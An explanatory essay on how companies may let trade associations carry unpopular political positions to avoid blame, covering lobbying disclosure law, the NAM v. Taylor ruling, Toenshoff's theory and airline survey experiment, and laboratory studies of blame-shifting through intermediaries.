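# How companies use trade associations to avoid blame for unpopular political positions, and whether AI developers do so

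## What is reputational buffering, and how much can outsiders see?

Reputational buffering is the practice of letting a trade association promote a political position that would damage a company's reputation if the company held it openly. It is one form of corporate political activity, the term for what companies do to influence government, such as lobbying, donating to campaigns and working through associations. A trade association is a group that member companies fund, mainly through dues, to lobby on behalf of an industry. Some are narrow, like the Regional Airline Association, while others, like the US Chamber of Commerce, accept businesses of any size and sector.

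Buffering gives a company deniability, the ability to say credibly that the association's position is not its own. Deniability is strongest when attributability is weakest, meaning that outsiders cannot easily trace a political position to a particular company. Readers can be sure whose view a letter on a company's own letterhead expresses, but they can learn very little about any one member's view from a letter by an association with four hundred members. Critics have long suspected companies of exploiting that difference, and they now suspect the same of AI developers that call for safety rules while associations they belong to oppose safety laws.

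### Four conditions

A case is one of buffering when all of the following hold:

1. The company favours the position that the association takes.
2. Owning the position publicly would be costly to the company, for instance in customers, staff or investors.
3. The company leaves the position to the association for that reason.
4. Audiences blame the company less than they would if it had argued the position itself.

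Researchers can study from outside whether a company is blamed and how much it is harmed, for example through surveys. They have much more difficulty learning what the company privately wants and why it chose one channel over another, because the evidence is in internal emails and people's memories. A company might also try to buffer and be blamed anyway, so blame is useful evidence of whether the tactic works but little evidence of what the company intended.

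Most accusations of buffering start from a position gap, the difference between what a company and its associations say about a policy. A gap alone doesn't establish any of the four conditions. For example, a drinks company might endorse a bottle-deposit law while its association testifies against it. The company may have meant what it said and lost the argument inside the association. Its customers may not care about bottle deposits, in which case openly opposing the law would have done it no harm. The association may have acted on the wishes of its other members, regardless of what this company wanted. And shoppers who hear about the testimony may blame the company anyway. Many gaps have innocent explanations, and an accuser needs to rule them out before calling a gap buffering.

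Buffering also doesn't require a company to contradict its association. The drinks company could have said nothing about bottle deposits while its association fought the law. Staying silent on a policy to avoid blame while an association lobbies on it is called strategic silence. A search for contradictions will miss it, because the company has made no statement to compare with the association's.

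### Secret funding and hypocrisy

People often confuse this complaint with two others about corporate politics. One is secret funding, where the payer is hidden. *Corporate Political Activity*, a primer from the Center for Political Accountability, which tracks companies' election spending, gives the example of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company that gave millions of dollars to a fund controlled by the speaker of the state's House of Representatives. Lobbying can be secretive in a similar way. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. Taylor* (2009), a federal appeals court's ruling on lobbying disclosure, Judge Merrick Garland recounts that members of Congress complained in 2007 of "stealth coalitions", groups with innocent-sounding names that lobby without identifying the interests behind them.

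Reputational buffering can protect a company even when its membership in a trade association is public, whereas secret funding stops protecting it once someone identifies it as the funder. The company can still say that it joined for other reasons and disagrees with the association on a particular bill. This protects the company because outsiders who know that it pays dues still can't be sure what it wanted.

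Hypocrisy is a conflict between words and conduct, by whatever channel. The Center for Political Accountability lists Walmart, Coca-Cola, Amazon and others as companies that had policies or goals for cutting their own emissions, but whose corporate money also helped elect state attorneys general who then fought emissions cuts in nine court cases. This conflict is real, but it is poor evidence of buffering. Donors lose control of their money once it enters a third-party group, as the Center warns in the same primer, and a company may have given for reasons unrelated to climate. A company can also be hypocritical without a buffer, by lobbying in its own name against its advertised principles, and a company that has never spoken on the subject can use a buffer without contradicting itself.

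### How an association reaches a position

Trade associations depend on dues from voluntary members. More members bring more money but also more diverse interests, which are hard to coordinate if an association grows too broad. *Why Trade Associations Matter* (Lawton, Rajwani and Minto, 2018) traces this tension through the research on trade associations.

Trade associations' procedures differ, but many follow a similar pattern. A board on which member companies hold seats sets priorities and approves the budget, and policy committees of members' employees handle particular subjects. When a bill appears, the association's staff draft a letter or testimony, ask the relevant committee for objections, revise the draft, and publish it under the association's name. Some associations seek consensus, while others settle disputes by majority vote. On routine matters, staff may apply a policy the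 board has already adopted.

How an association makes decisions affects what an outsider can infer about its members' views. If it requires consensus, its position on a bill suggests that no member objected strongly enough to stop it, though some may have let it pass out of indifference. Under majority voting, a company can vote against a position and still have its dues spent promoting it. If staff apply standing policy, a member may not have considered the bill at all.

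Lawton and colleagues report that the interests of an industry's largest firms primarily drive what its associations do, and they suggest that large members may be able to push their own agendas on the rest. It is therefore reasonable to look at the biggest members first. But this is a tendency across many associations, and two large members may want opposite things on a given bill.

Outsiders rarely learn which members argued for which position, because committees meet in private, drafts circulate only among members, and the published letter is issued in the association's name. Some associations also keep their membership lists confidential. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), the largest industrial trade association in the United States, told the court in the *Taylor* case that this was its policy. The secrecy means that a company that wrote the text doesn't have to admit it,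 while a company that opposed the position in committee has little evidence that it did.

### What US federal law reveals

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers lobbying of Congress and the federal executive branch. Lobbying firms must register under it, as must organisations with their own lobbyists, including trade associations. A person counts as a lobbyist after making more than one contact with a covered official for a client, if lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of the time they work for that client over three months. A firm registers for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying, and an organisation with in-house lobbyists registers once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. These thresholds come from the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), and the next adjustment is due on 1 January 2029, according to the Clerk's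 *Notices and Announcements* (2026).

Registrants then file a quarterly report that lists the issues and bill numbers they lobbied on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, the names of their lobbyists, and their lobbying income or expenses. They do not have to state which side they took. A company with its own lobbyists must also include in its expenses the share of its association dues that pays for lobbying, but the report shows a single total, so readers cannot tell how much went through each association. If a company and its association both list the same bill, the required entries may not show whether they took the same side.

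The rules on naming members have changed twice. The first federal lobbying statute, passed in 1946, required registered lobbyists to identify everyone who contributed $500 or more to their efforts. Under the law that replaced it in 1995, when an association hires lobbyists, the client is the association, not its members. Lobbyists still had to name any organisation that contributed more than $10,000 in six months and planned, supervised or controlled the lobbying "in whole or in major part". The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) later explained that this exception never affected groups like itself because, as long as several members were involved, no single one reached the threshold.

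In 2007 Congress tightened the test, and a registrant must now name any organisation that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter to fund the lobbying and "actively participates" in planning, supervising or controlling it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits compliance for Congress each year, restated the rule as current law in *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026).

Much depends on what counts as active participation. According to the Clerk of the House, it includes helping to choose lobbyists, setting priorities among bills, designing strategy, and serving on a committee with responsibility for lobbying decisions. Paying dues does not count, and neither does attending a general meeting or answering an occasional technical question. The guidance, which lacks the force of law, works through five examples:

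| What each member contributes | What the member's employee does | Must the registration name the member? |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 of annual dues toward lobbying, in an association of 20 | Sits on the board of an association whose mission is in substantial part lobbying | Yes |
| $20,000 of annual dues toward lobbying, in an association of 1,000 | Sits on a board that only approves the overall lobbying budget, while a separate committee directs the work | No |
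| $1,000 a month in dues, in an association of 1,000 | Sits on the group that plans and supervises lobbying strategy | No, because the payment is too small |
| $30,000 a month toward lobbying, in an association of 100 | Attends the annual meeting, informally hands over a list of legislative priorities, helps answer lobbyists' occasional questions | No |
| $50,000 to a coalition of ten | Belongs to the informal group that directs strategy | Yes |

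The fourth example is the most useful to a company that wants to buffer its reputation. The company could put $360,000 a year into an association's lobbying and tell the association's staff which bills it cares about, without appearing in the filing.

Even an active participant can usually avoid being named in the association's registration. The association can leave it out if a public web page already lists it as a member or contributor and the registration gives the address of that page. The only exception is a member that runs the lobbying "in whole or in major part", which the guidance puts at roughly 20 percent of control or supervision. If an association publishes its membership list, its registration may therefore add nothing to what the website shows.

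### The manufacturers' challenge

NAM sued in February 2008 to overturn the 2007 rule. It had more than 11,000 corporate members, hundreds of which contributed more than the threshold. It argued that the rule violated the First Amendment because disclosure would scare members away from policy work, and that the phrase "actively participates" was unconstitutionally vague.

In a declaration for the case, NAM's general counsel said that the association regularly lobbied on "hot-button issues", including global warming and nuclear power, and that taking unpopular positions might expose identified members to boycotts, shareholder suits and other harassment. This is close to an insider's description of the harms that buffering would avoid, but it is weak evidence that those harms are real. NAM was trying to win a lawsuit, and it supported the declaration with five newspaper articles and one court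 case, none of which mentioned NAM. Its website already named more than 250 members, yet NAM gave no example of anyone being harmed because of their link to it.

The appeals court upheld the rule in September 2009. Garland, writing for the court, found that it would survive even the strictest constitutional test, because the public and Congress have a compelling interest in knowing "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much". He rejected the argument that the rule was too vague, noting that the Supreme Court had already accepted nearly the same words in rules restricting federal employees' political activity.

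NAM complained that the rule was badly designed, since an association need not link its active participants to the issues on which it lobbied. Garland replied in the opinion that the Constitution does not oblige Congress to demand every disclosure it could. He added that the website exemption lets members avoid "the risk of more direct association with controversial lobbying campaigns". NAM had said it feared disclosure of members' ties to particular issues, but the law never required that. A company named in a filing is on record as helping to direct the association's lobbying in general, which might cover dozens of bills.

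Few of the lobbyists in the latest GAO audit reported working with such organisations. This could be because few members direct their associations' lobbying, most qualify for an exemption, or some registrants leave names out. GAO cannot tell which, because it has no independent source for checking what lobbyists report about this.

The act does not cover much of modern advocacy. Its definition of lobbying excludes grassroots campaigns that urge the public to contact officials, as well as the lobbying of state governments. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) describes how paid influencers, public relations work and polling are also largely exempt. Congress has shown little interest in changing that.

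### California and the European Union

California publishes lists of who supports and opposes a bill, which the federal reports lack. Before a committee of the state legislature hears a bill, its staff publish an analysis that normally ends with the organisations that have registered support or opposition, usually by letter. Some register as "oppose unless amended", which means they formally oppose the bill but would stop if legislators made stated changes. These lists make position gaps easy to find, since a company and its association may appear on opposite sides. They are less helpful when a company isn't listed, because it may have no view, or it may have a strong one and be content for only its association to register a position.

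The EU Transparency Register is based on a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Organisations must register to get certain kinds of access, such as meetings with commissioners, so most that lobby seriously in Brussels do. Entries list the EU policies an organisation follows, its estimated lobbying costs, and its memberships, so it is fairly easy to connect a company with its associations. The register does not record positions on particular laws. Readers have to look for those in the consultation responses that the Commission publishes, but an association's submission gives the agreed view and seldom identifies the members who pressed for it.

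## Why would a company let an association carry an unpopular position?

A large company gives up some control when it lobbies through an association. It has to agree on the text with its competitors, and it can't easily ask for details that would help it alone. In return, members pool their money and expertise, and legislators may take a demand more seriously when a whole industry makes it. Researchers have usually explained the choice of channel by these trade-offs and by company size, since small companies can rarely afford their own lobbyists. In *Collective irresponsibility* (2026), the political scientist Christina Toenshoff adds reputation as a reason. In her theory, companies let associations argue for positions their customers would dislike, and argue for the popular ones themselves.

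### How the theory works

Lobbying gives customers information about a company. When a carmaker fights an emissions rule, customers who want the rule learn that the company disagrees with them and can guess that its cars are far from meeting the new standard. Few customers read consultation responses, but campaign groups and journalists do, and they sometimes get notes of private meetings through leaks or freedom of information requests. Customers who dislike what they hear can buy from someone else, investors can sell their shares, and good recruits can apply elsewhere.

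Lobbying through an association does a company less damage than lobbying in its own name, partly because the company can deny supporting the position. Even if outsiders blame every member, they blame them all equally. A passenger annoyed with one airline can easily book with another, but avoiding every airline in the association would mean taking the train. Shared blame therefore gives passengers no reason to choose one member airline over another.

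Sharing blame through an association does a company little harm as long as its customers have no convenient alternative. The risk grows if a rival publicly breaks with the association, because customers then know which company to switch to.

Toenshoff describes four options a company has on any policy. It can stay out, lobby in its own name, try to get an association to lobby, or do both. It chooses by weighing the cost of lobbying, the chance of changing the policy, and the effect on its reputation.

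Drawing on interviews with association representatives, Toenshoff treats an association's position as an average of what its members want, weighted by the time and effort each puts into influencing it. Suppose an association has two members, and regulators could set a rule anywhere from 0 (no limits) to 100 (the strictest limits). One member wants 80 and the other wants 20. If they push equally hard, the association asks for 50. If the second member pushes three times as hard, the association asks for 35. Real associations are less tidy, since under majority voting a company on the losing side could push hard without changing the association's position.

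When members agree on a policy, the association takes the position they share, and each company only has to decide whether to speak as well. Speaking adds to the pressure on legislators, but a company vulnerable to its customers' opinions has reason to stay quiet if the position is unpopular. If the position is popular, the company has reason to join in and take some credit.

When members disagree, one that wants a strict, popular rule gets no public credit for arguing in a closed committee, so it may lobby under its own name instead. A member that wants a weak rule can't do that safely, so it has more reason to fight for control of the association. The association might end up too divided to take a strong position. But if the member that wants the strict rule doesn't think the internal fight is worth the trouble, the association will side with the less popular view. In 2024, for example,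 Ryanair and easyJet argued for comprehensive EU monitoring of airlines' emissions other than carbon dioxide, while the association they belonged to, Airlines for Europe, tried to weaken it.

Gaps between a company's position and its association's can therefore mislead anyone looking for buffering. When members disagree, the company with a visible gap is, according to the theory, sincere in its public support for the popular position, while the companies using the association as a buffer stay quiet.

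Critics often suspect that a company publicly supports a law while privately asking its association to block it. None of the four options covers this, since Toenshoff assumes that a company lobbying in its own name asks for what it wants. The tactic is possible, but it is riskier than silence. A public endorsement helps the law pass, and if the company's private request leaks, customers learn both what it wanted and that it lied. The tactic makes most sense when the endorsement is too vague to help any particular bill.

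Trade associations have little to fear from consumers because they are funded by members' dues. Shoppers can't boycott a carmakers' association, which sells them nothing. It has to please its members instead, and members who want to avoid public attention will value an association that is willing to be disliked.

Toenshoff suggests that cover for unpopular positions could help explain why large companies keep paying dues. Successful lobbying benefits every company in the industry, including those that contributed nothing, so scholars have long asked what members get that outsiders don't. Cover could be reason enough to join, but this is only a partial answer, because a company that never joined can also keep quiet and let the association take the blame. Members get both cover and a say in what the association asks for.

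### Which companies it applies to

The theory is about large companies. A small company is unlikely to lobby alone or to influence its association, and journalists and campaigners seldom pay attention to its politics. It therefore has no real choice between lobbying directly and lobbying through an association.

The company must also depend on people who can punish it for an unpopular position. Toenshoff concentrates on consumer-facing companies, whose retail customers can identify them and switch to a competitor. The supporting material for *Collective Irresponsibility* classifies a company as consumer-facing if it gets at least 25 percent of its revenue from products sold to retail consumers, its customers can tell that it is the producer, and it has no monopoly or near monopoly in that business. Apple, Mars and easyJet qualify, but the train maker Alstom and the drug company Novo Nordisk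 do not. An electricity supplier with a local monopoly can oppose a popular law without losing many customers, because they have no other supplier.

A company's choice depends on whether the position is unpopular with the people it relies on, who may disagree with the general public. A mining company's investors, for example, might welcome its fight against a carbon tax. Investors and employees could in principle exert the same pressure as consumers, so a company with few retail customers might still let an association carry the position for fear of losing its engineers. But Toenshoff tested only consumers, and the theory is more speculative when applied to other groups.

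### Volkswagen and Bosch

Toenshoff's main example comes from the European car industry. In 2020 the EU began debating Euro 7, a set of stricter limits on pollution from car exhausts. Volkswagen, Europe's largest carmaker, did not want to invest in new technology to clean up combustion engines. It lobbied harder, but through the European and German carmakers' associations, and made no public statement for or against the rules. Robert Bosch, Germany's largest maker of car parts, also objected to the cost, but it answered the EU's public consultations under its own name and arranged its own meetings with policymakers.

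The usual explanations don't account for this difference. Volkswagen had more than twice as many lobbyists in Brussels as Bosch, so it could have lobbied alone. Carmakers broadly agreed about Euro 7, and the car-parts makers' association took much the same line as Bosch, so neither company was at odds with its association. But Volkswagen was more exposed to blame. It sells to the public, is publicly traded, and had already had a scandal over exhaust emissions. Bosch belongs to a foundation and the Bosch family, and its car-parts business doesn't sell directly to retail customers.

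A year later the EU consulted on phasing out combustion engines. This time Volkswagen lobbied in its own name for strict carbon dioxide targets. It had ambitious goals for electric cars, so strict targets suited it, and it could advertise its position. Ford and Volvo supported a ban on combustion engines from 2035, while powerful car associations opposed it.

The 2021 episode is weaker evidence than it looks, because Volkswagen disagreed with its associations and had to speak for itself if it wanted policymakers to hear its view, whether or not it cared about its image. The comparison with Bosch in 2020 is more useful, because both companies had an association already making their case and only Volkswagen stayed quiet. But Bosch sells washing machines and power tools to the public under its own name, so it also risked public blame, though less than Volkswagen did. Toenshoff chose these two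 companies to illustrate a theory, and Volkswagen's motive is inferred from its circumstances.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a company's best choice can change. Suppose that defeating a bill is worth 100 to the company and that lobbying costs nothing. Lobbying only on its own behalf raises the chance of defeat by 6 percentage points, lobbying only through the association raises it by 5, and doing both raises it by 8. Before any effect on reputation, the three options are worth 6, 5 and 8.

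Now suppose the company would lose 8 if customers held it responsible for opposing the bill. The chance that they do is 0.5 if the company speaks in its own name, with or without the association, and 0.1 if only the association speaks. The expected loss is therefore 4 if the company speaks and 0.8 if only the association does. The table gives the net result for this case and two variations. In the first variation, customers hardly care and the loss is 1. In the second, the company's position is popular, so it gains 8 if customers link the position to it.

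| Effect on the company if customers link it to the position | Company alone | Association only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 8 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Loss of 1 | 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 | 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 | 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 |
| Gain of 8 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 5 + 0.8 = 5.8 | 8 + 4 = 12 |

When the loss is 8, the company does best by staying silent and letting the association speak alone, even though speaking up would improve its chance of winning. In the other two cases, it does best by speaking alongside the association.

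Speaking up adds 3 points of influence but raises the chance of blame by 0.4, so it is worthwhile unless the possible loss from blame exceeds 7.5. The company would face the same tradeoff if the association were going to oppose the bill anyway, so outsiders can't tell from its silence whether it pushed the association or just left it alone.

A company can also have too much at stake to stay silent. If defeating the bill is worth 200, using both channels yields 12 and using only the association yields 9.2, so the company speaks up despite the risk. Better disclosure can have the same effect. If outsiders get better at tracing the association's position to its members, and the 0.1 rises to 0.2, the association-only option yields 3.4, which is less than the 4 from doing both. The company would then have no reason to hide its position and would start opposing the bill openly, rather than dropping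 its opposition as people who want more disclosure may hope.

The example leaves out one way to avoid blame, which is to change the request. *Do Companies Try to Avoid Public Backlash?* (Sumner 2022) describes two broad strategies for companies that worry about their brand: hiding their political activity, or making it more palatable. A company could do both. For instance, a carmaker might publicly ask for two more years to comply with a rule and let its association argue against the rule itself.

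### Other ways to hide

Trade associations are only one way for a company to keep its name off its political activity. *Theoretical Light in Empirical Darkness* (Jia, Markus and Werner, 2023) develops a general theory of why law-abiding companies conceal such activity. It distinguishes organisational concealment, where another body such as a think tank lobbies for the company, from informational concealment, where the company manipulates public information to hide its lobbying. *What Makes Companies Choose Dark Money?*, from Werner's business school, the McCombs School of Business, gives further examples, such as secretly creating a "citizens' coalition" or lobbying people who aren't obvious political players. Lobbying through a trade association is a mild form of organisational concealment, because everyone can see that an industry body is speaking and the company's membership may be public.

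The theory compares the benefits of concealment with its costs, given how policymakers, competitors and the public would respond. In a 2020 version, Jia and colleagues held the amount of a company's political activity on an issue constant and asked only how much of it the company would hide. Their basic answer is that a company hides more when this raises its expected return from the activity.

One prediction is that companies hide their positions more when concealment is cheap and exposure would do them little harm. A company that already pays association dues for other reasons can have the association carry an unpopular position at little extra cost. Exposure would do little harm because this practice is legal and common.

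It is hard to say how much exposure costs a company. *Going Dark* (Guedhami, Knill and colleagues, 2025) studied three leaks that revealed the corporate donors of US political groups that don't have to name them. It compared each company's Tobin's Q, roughly its market value relative to the book value of its assets, with that of other listed companies for two years before and after the leak. Donors to the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative policy group, gained 2.8 percent, and donors to a Republican governors' committee gained 7.7 percent. But companies linked to Americans for Job Security, which had paid for attack advertisements against Barack Obama, lost 14.1 percent.

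The loss is the most relevant of these figures because Americans for Job Security had the same tax status as a trade association, but it is also the least reliable. It is based on 16 companies, seven of them linked only through a board member's donation. The leak came in October 2019, so the following two years included the pandemic, which hurt some industries much more than others. Even the direction of the effect can depend on the measure. Share prices of the Council's donors fell around the time of the leak, but their Tobin's Q later rose. Guedhami and colleagues conclude that companies hide donations to avoid reputational damage, retaliation by politicians and conflict with their public political stance. The results are compatible with this, but they also suggest that some companies hid donations that investors would have welcomed. Managers decide whether to hide a donation based on the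 damage they expect, which could differ greatly from the damage that occurs.

Jia and colleagues also predict more concealment when a lawmaker's support is harder to win. In that case, the company may be protecting the politician's reputation as well as its own. Shanor, McDonnell and Werner (2021), in *Corporate Political Power*, found that as US companies' reputations worsened, they shifted from donations by their political action committees, which anyone can trace to a particular candidate, towards less traceable activity such as lobbying. They did so partly because politicians refuse or return traceable donations from disreputable companies. An association could also help, since a legislator can say that they listened to an industry and not to its most disliked member. But the finding doesn't show that companies use associations this way. Lobbying is less traceable because the public can't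 see whom the company targeted, and a company with its own lobbyists still reports its spending under its own name.

### Private gains and shared interests

The remaining prediction fits trade associations less well. According to the McCombs School of Business, the model implies that companies are more likely to hide their activity on issues where they get most of the benefits or bear most of the costs. A company might want to hide in such cases because a tax break that only it can use looks like a favour, and the public can easily guess who lobbied for it.

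An association is a poor tool for winning such a favour. Its other members would get nothing from the tax break, and any that compete with the company would be worse off. They have no reason to let the association spend their dues on it. The company would do better with a think tank or a front group that has no other members to satisfy. Associations are better suited to issues where costs fall on many members at once, like a carbon tax. On those issues each company bears only part of the cost, so under the model it has less reason to hide.

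The two theories also differ on stakes. In the worked example, a company with twice as much to gain stopped hiding, because leaving the bill to the association meant giving up some influence. Jia and colleagues' 2020 version keeps the amount of activity fixed, so hiding doesn't mean doing less. That assumption may fit a company that can pay a front group to make exactly the argument it wants, but it fits an association less well because each member shares control of the message.

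The conflict is only partial, because a rule's costs could be concentrated on five companies that share an association and fight the rule together. Large members can also sometimes persuade an association to pursue benefits that are largely private. Toenshoff's weighted average suggests this would be easiest when one member cares a great deal about a bill and the others are indifferent. That member then supplies nearly all the effort, and the association adopts something close to its position. Opposition from other members would stop this.

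Such a company would win the association's support, but the association would do little to hide the company's role. If an association with four hundred members suddenly campaigns on a bill that affects only one of them, outsiders can guess which one asked. Buffering should therefore work best where several recognisable companies share an interest, because the association is then willing to act and nobody can tell which member is responsible. Evidence that companies hide their private dealings, for example through front groups, would support Jia and colleagues, but we would learn little from it about trade associations.

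### What the data should show

In The Daily Texan's *Study from UT researcher theorizes why companies conceal political activity* (2023), Werner said the concealment theory is meant to help researchers act like investigative reporters and check whether its predictions are true. Toenshoff's theory is easier to check because it concerns positions that companies and associations take in public.

If Toenshoff is right, consumer-facing companies should take more popular positions than their associations do, and the gap should be wider for them than for companies that sell to other businesses. Ordinary disagreement inside associations would also produce gaps, but there is no obvious reason those gaps would be wider for consumer-facing companies. However, a retailer may support climate laws simply because they cost it less than they cost a steelmaker. Comparing companies within the same industry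 reduces the effect of such cost differences.

A consumer-facing company should often stay quiet when its association takes an unpopular position, but seldom when the position is popular. A company that stays quiet to save money would do so in both cases. Silence can therefore help researchers distinguish blame avoidance from saving money, provided that they can observe associations on both sides of an issue. Toenshoff looked for both the gaps and the silences in records of climate lobbying.

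If companies use associations to avoid blame, the same company should also switch between speaking for itself and speaking through its association as its position becomes more or less popular. Volkswagen did this between 2020 and 2021, but a convincing test would need many companies, and cases where the company agreed with its association throughout. A company that disagrees with its association may speak up only to correct the record about its own position.

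This reasoning assumes that audiences blame a company less for its association's lobbying than for its own. Toenshoff tested that assumption with a survey experiment. If customers punished members just as severely for an association's position, and moved their business to rivals outside the association, companies would gain little by staying quiet.

The concealment theory also predicts that companies would use associations less for unpopular positions if a new rule made it easier to trace an association's positions to particular members, because associations would then offer less cover. Some companies might drop those positions, while others might defend them openly or use a channel the rule didn't cover. Association lobbying would show the same decline in each case, so a researcher would also need data on other channels to test the theory.

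## Do people blame a company less when its association does the lobbying?

Toenshoff ran a survey experiment to test whether customers react more mildly to an association's lobbying than to a company's own, and preregistered the plan before collecting any data. The respondents were 992 people in Germany, 895 in the Netherlands, 882 in France and 869 in Italy. Quotas for gender, age, region and income made each sample resemble the country's population. Italians are much less concerned about climate change than the EU average, and the Dutch much more.

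### Two airlines and a train

All respondents first read that air travel emits a lot of carbon dioxide and that governments were debating policies to limit these emissions. A control group read nothing else. The others also read about lobbying by one or more of three actors: an airline that opposed climate policy, an airline that supported it, and an airline association that opposed it. Toenshoff used every combination of these actors, which made eight versions of the text, including the control. The control version and the version that mentioned only the association each went to about a fifth of the sample, twice as many people as any other version, because they mattered most for the comparison. The text called the airlines Airline A and Airline B, and Toenshoff randomized which one opposed climate policy for each respondent.

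Respondents then imagined booking a holiday in another European country and made six choices. Four were between the two airlines. In one, the flights were identical, and in the other three, the opposing airline was cheaper by €4, €8 or €30. The other two choices were between one of the airlines and a train that cost the same but took longer and involved a change. Respondents also rated how attractive each option was and how climate-friendly each airline was, and said whether they were willing to fly less in future.

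The table shows how much more often respondents chose the supportive airline over the opposing one than the control group did, averaged over the four choices between airlines.

| Whose lobbying respondents read about | Shift towards the supportive airline (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Opposing airline | 28 |
| Supportive airline | 28 |
| Both airlines | 38 |
| Association | No effect |
| Association and opposing airline | About 21 |
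| Association and supportive airline | 30 |
| All three | 36 |

An airline lost many hypothetical customers to its rival when it fought climate policy under its own name, but none when respondents read only about the association. The theory predicts this difference, but the design nearly guaranteed that the airline would lose no customers in the association case, because those respondents knew nothing that distinguished Airline A from Airline B. The letters were assigned at random, so even a general preference for the letter A would have cancelled out.

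The choices that included the train are more informative, because respondents who were angry with the whole industry could have chosen the train instead of flying. Reading about the association's lobbying had no significant effect on whether respondents chose the plane or the train, or on whether they said they would fly less. This was true even of those who cared most about climate policy, although they reacted most strongly to lobbying by a single airline.

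The data are somewhat noisy. Some versions of the text made respondents 3 to 9 points less likely to choose the opposing airline over the train, which makes sense. But respondents who read only about the supportive airline's lobbying also became slightly less likely to choose that airline over the train. Toenshoff suspects that some of them misread the text or mixed up the airlines. The main results hold in each country, at each price difference, and among respondents who correctly recalled what they had read.

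### Blame without a boycott

Respondents did blame the airlines for what the association did. Those who had read only about the association rated both airlines' flights as less attractive than the control group did. Their ratings of the airlines' climate-friendliness didn't fall, perhaps because respondents already expected little of the airlines, which the control group rated 4.9 out of 10.

The association therefore protected the airlines even though their reputations suffered somewhat. Both airlines lost appeal, so neither became a better choice than the other, and respondents didn't dislike the industry enough to accept a slower journey. Suppose that news of an association's lobbying persuaded 2 percent of passengers to give up flying. Each airline would lose about 2 percent of its bookings and keep its market share. If the same number of passengers instead left one airline that carried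 5 percent of all traffic, it would lose 40 percent of its bookings, mostly to competitors.

This protection depends largely on rivals also staying silent. When respondents read about the association and the supportive airline, the supportive airline gained 30 points, even though they had read nothing about the opposing airline. It gained 36 points when all three lobbied and 38 when only the two airlines did. Staying silent therefore reduced the opposing airline's loss by only 6 to 8.5 points, compared with about 21 when its rival was also silent.

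The rival's public support accounted for most of the shift, which was already 28 points when respondents read only about the supportive airline and didn't know that an association was involved. A company that lets its association oppose a popular law may therefore be hurt more by a competitor that advertises its support for the law than by the association's reputation.

An association also helps a company that speaks openly. The opposing airline lost about 7 points less when respondents read that the association had lobbied too. Toenshoff argues that respondents assumed the other airline was a member and agreed with the association, so they saw less reason to switch to it. But the experiment didn't vary membership, so it doesn't show how customers would treat a company that stayed in an association if they knew its competitor had left.

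Toenshoff expects reactions outside the survey to be smaller. Respondents received information that few travellers would look for, made their choices immediately afterwards, and didn't have to pay for them. The 28 points are best read as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size. These conditions also make the train results more convincing, because people who won't give up a flight even in a survey are unlikely to give up a real one.

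But a slow train is a poor substitute for a flight, and products in other industries have closer substitutes. Shoppers annoyed by a bottled-water association's lobbying, for instance, could drink tap water. Toenshoff expects similar reactions in other high-emission industries and on issues such as labour rights and data protection, but the experiment covered only airline customers and climate policy.

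### Passing the decision to someone else

Laboratory experiments have tested a more general version of the question, using money instead of imaginary bookings. They show whom people punish when someone harms them through an intermediary, though they don't involve lobbying.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four, with 20 points to divide among them. A fair split gave everyone 5 points. An unfair split gave 9 each to two of the students, the decider and the deputy, and 1 each to the other two, the recipients. The decider could pick a split or leave the choice to the deputy. One of the recipients could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the other players. A point was worth about $2.40.

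When the decider picked the unfair split, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from the decider. When the deputy picked it, they took an average of 3.96 points from the deputy and only 1.31 from the decider. Recipients directed most of the punishment at the deputy even though they knew that the decider could have guaranteed a fair split and had instead left the choice to someone who profited from an unfair one.

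When recipients could not punish anyone, 17 percent of deciders delegated, compared with 56 percent when recipients could. The threat of punishment was the only difference between the two versions of the game, so this is good evidence that some people delegate to escape blame. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

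In a version with ten rounds, recipients continued to punish mainly the deputy. Deciders delegated in 53 percent of cases in the first five rounds and 66 percent in the last five.

In another version, the decider could leave the choice to a die but not to the deputy. Recipients took 2.98 points from deciders whose die produced the unfair split, and 4.64 from those who chose it themselves. The die therefore protected deciders somewhat, but much less than a deputy did. People seem to blame the decider less when there is somebody else to blame. A trade association has its own board, staff and president, so people could plausibly blame it instead of the company.

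These results don't automatically apply to companies. The players were students who risked a few dollars. The deputy was also free to choose the fair split, which makes the experiment a reasonable model of a company that accepts whatever position its association's members choose, but a poor one of a company that tells the association what to say.

### When the intermediary has little choice

Other experiments have limited or removed the intermediary's freedom to choose. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl 2013), the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Deciders who acted selfishly through the intermediary still received less punishment, and earned more, than those who did so directly.

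Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, used a different game. The first player could either divide $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to divide it to an intermediary, who had to accept the first player's price. If the price was $10, the intermediary had nothing left to share, so the poorer player got nothing, just as if the first player had kept all the money. A fourth player could then reduce the first player's earnings.

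The 64 participants each played every role once. On average they deducted $5.22 from a first player who kept the $10 and $4.30 from one who sold the game for $10. The intermediary reduced the punishment by about 18 percent, compared with 69 percent for the deputy in Zurich. The two games differ in several ways, including whether the intermediary can be punished, but one likely reason for the gap is that Coffman's intermediary had no decision left to make. If so, an association would protect a company better when its members appear to have made their own choice than when it appears to speak for just one member.

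Participants who had sold the game when they were the first player also punished other sellers less than participants who hadn't. Using a third party didn't clearly reduce punishment in every version of the experiment. In one, the first player could allow a third party to take money, and the average punishment was $3.67 with the third party and $4.08 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

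In a separate study of charitable giving, Coffman found that intermediaries also reduce credit, as people rewarded donors less when the donation went through an intermediary. This fits the other half of Toenshoff's theory, in which companies argue for popular positions under their own names because they would get little credit for an association's work.

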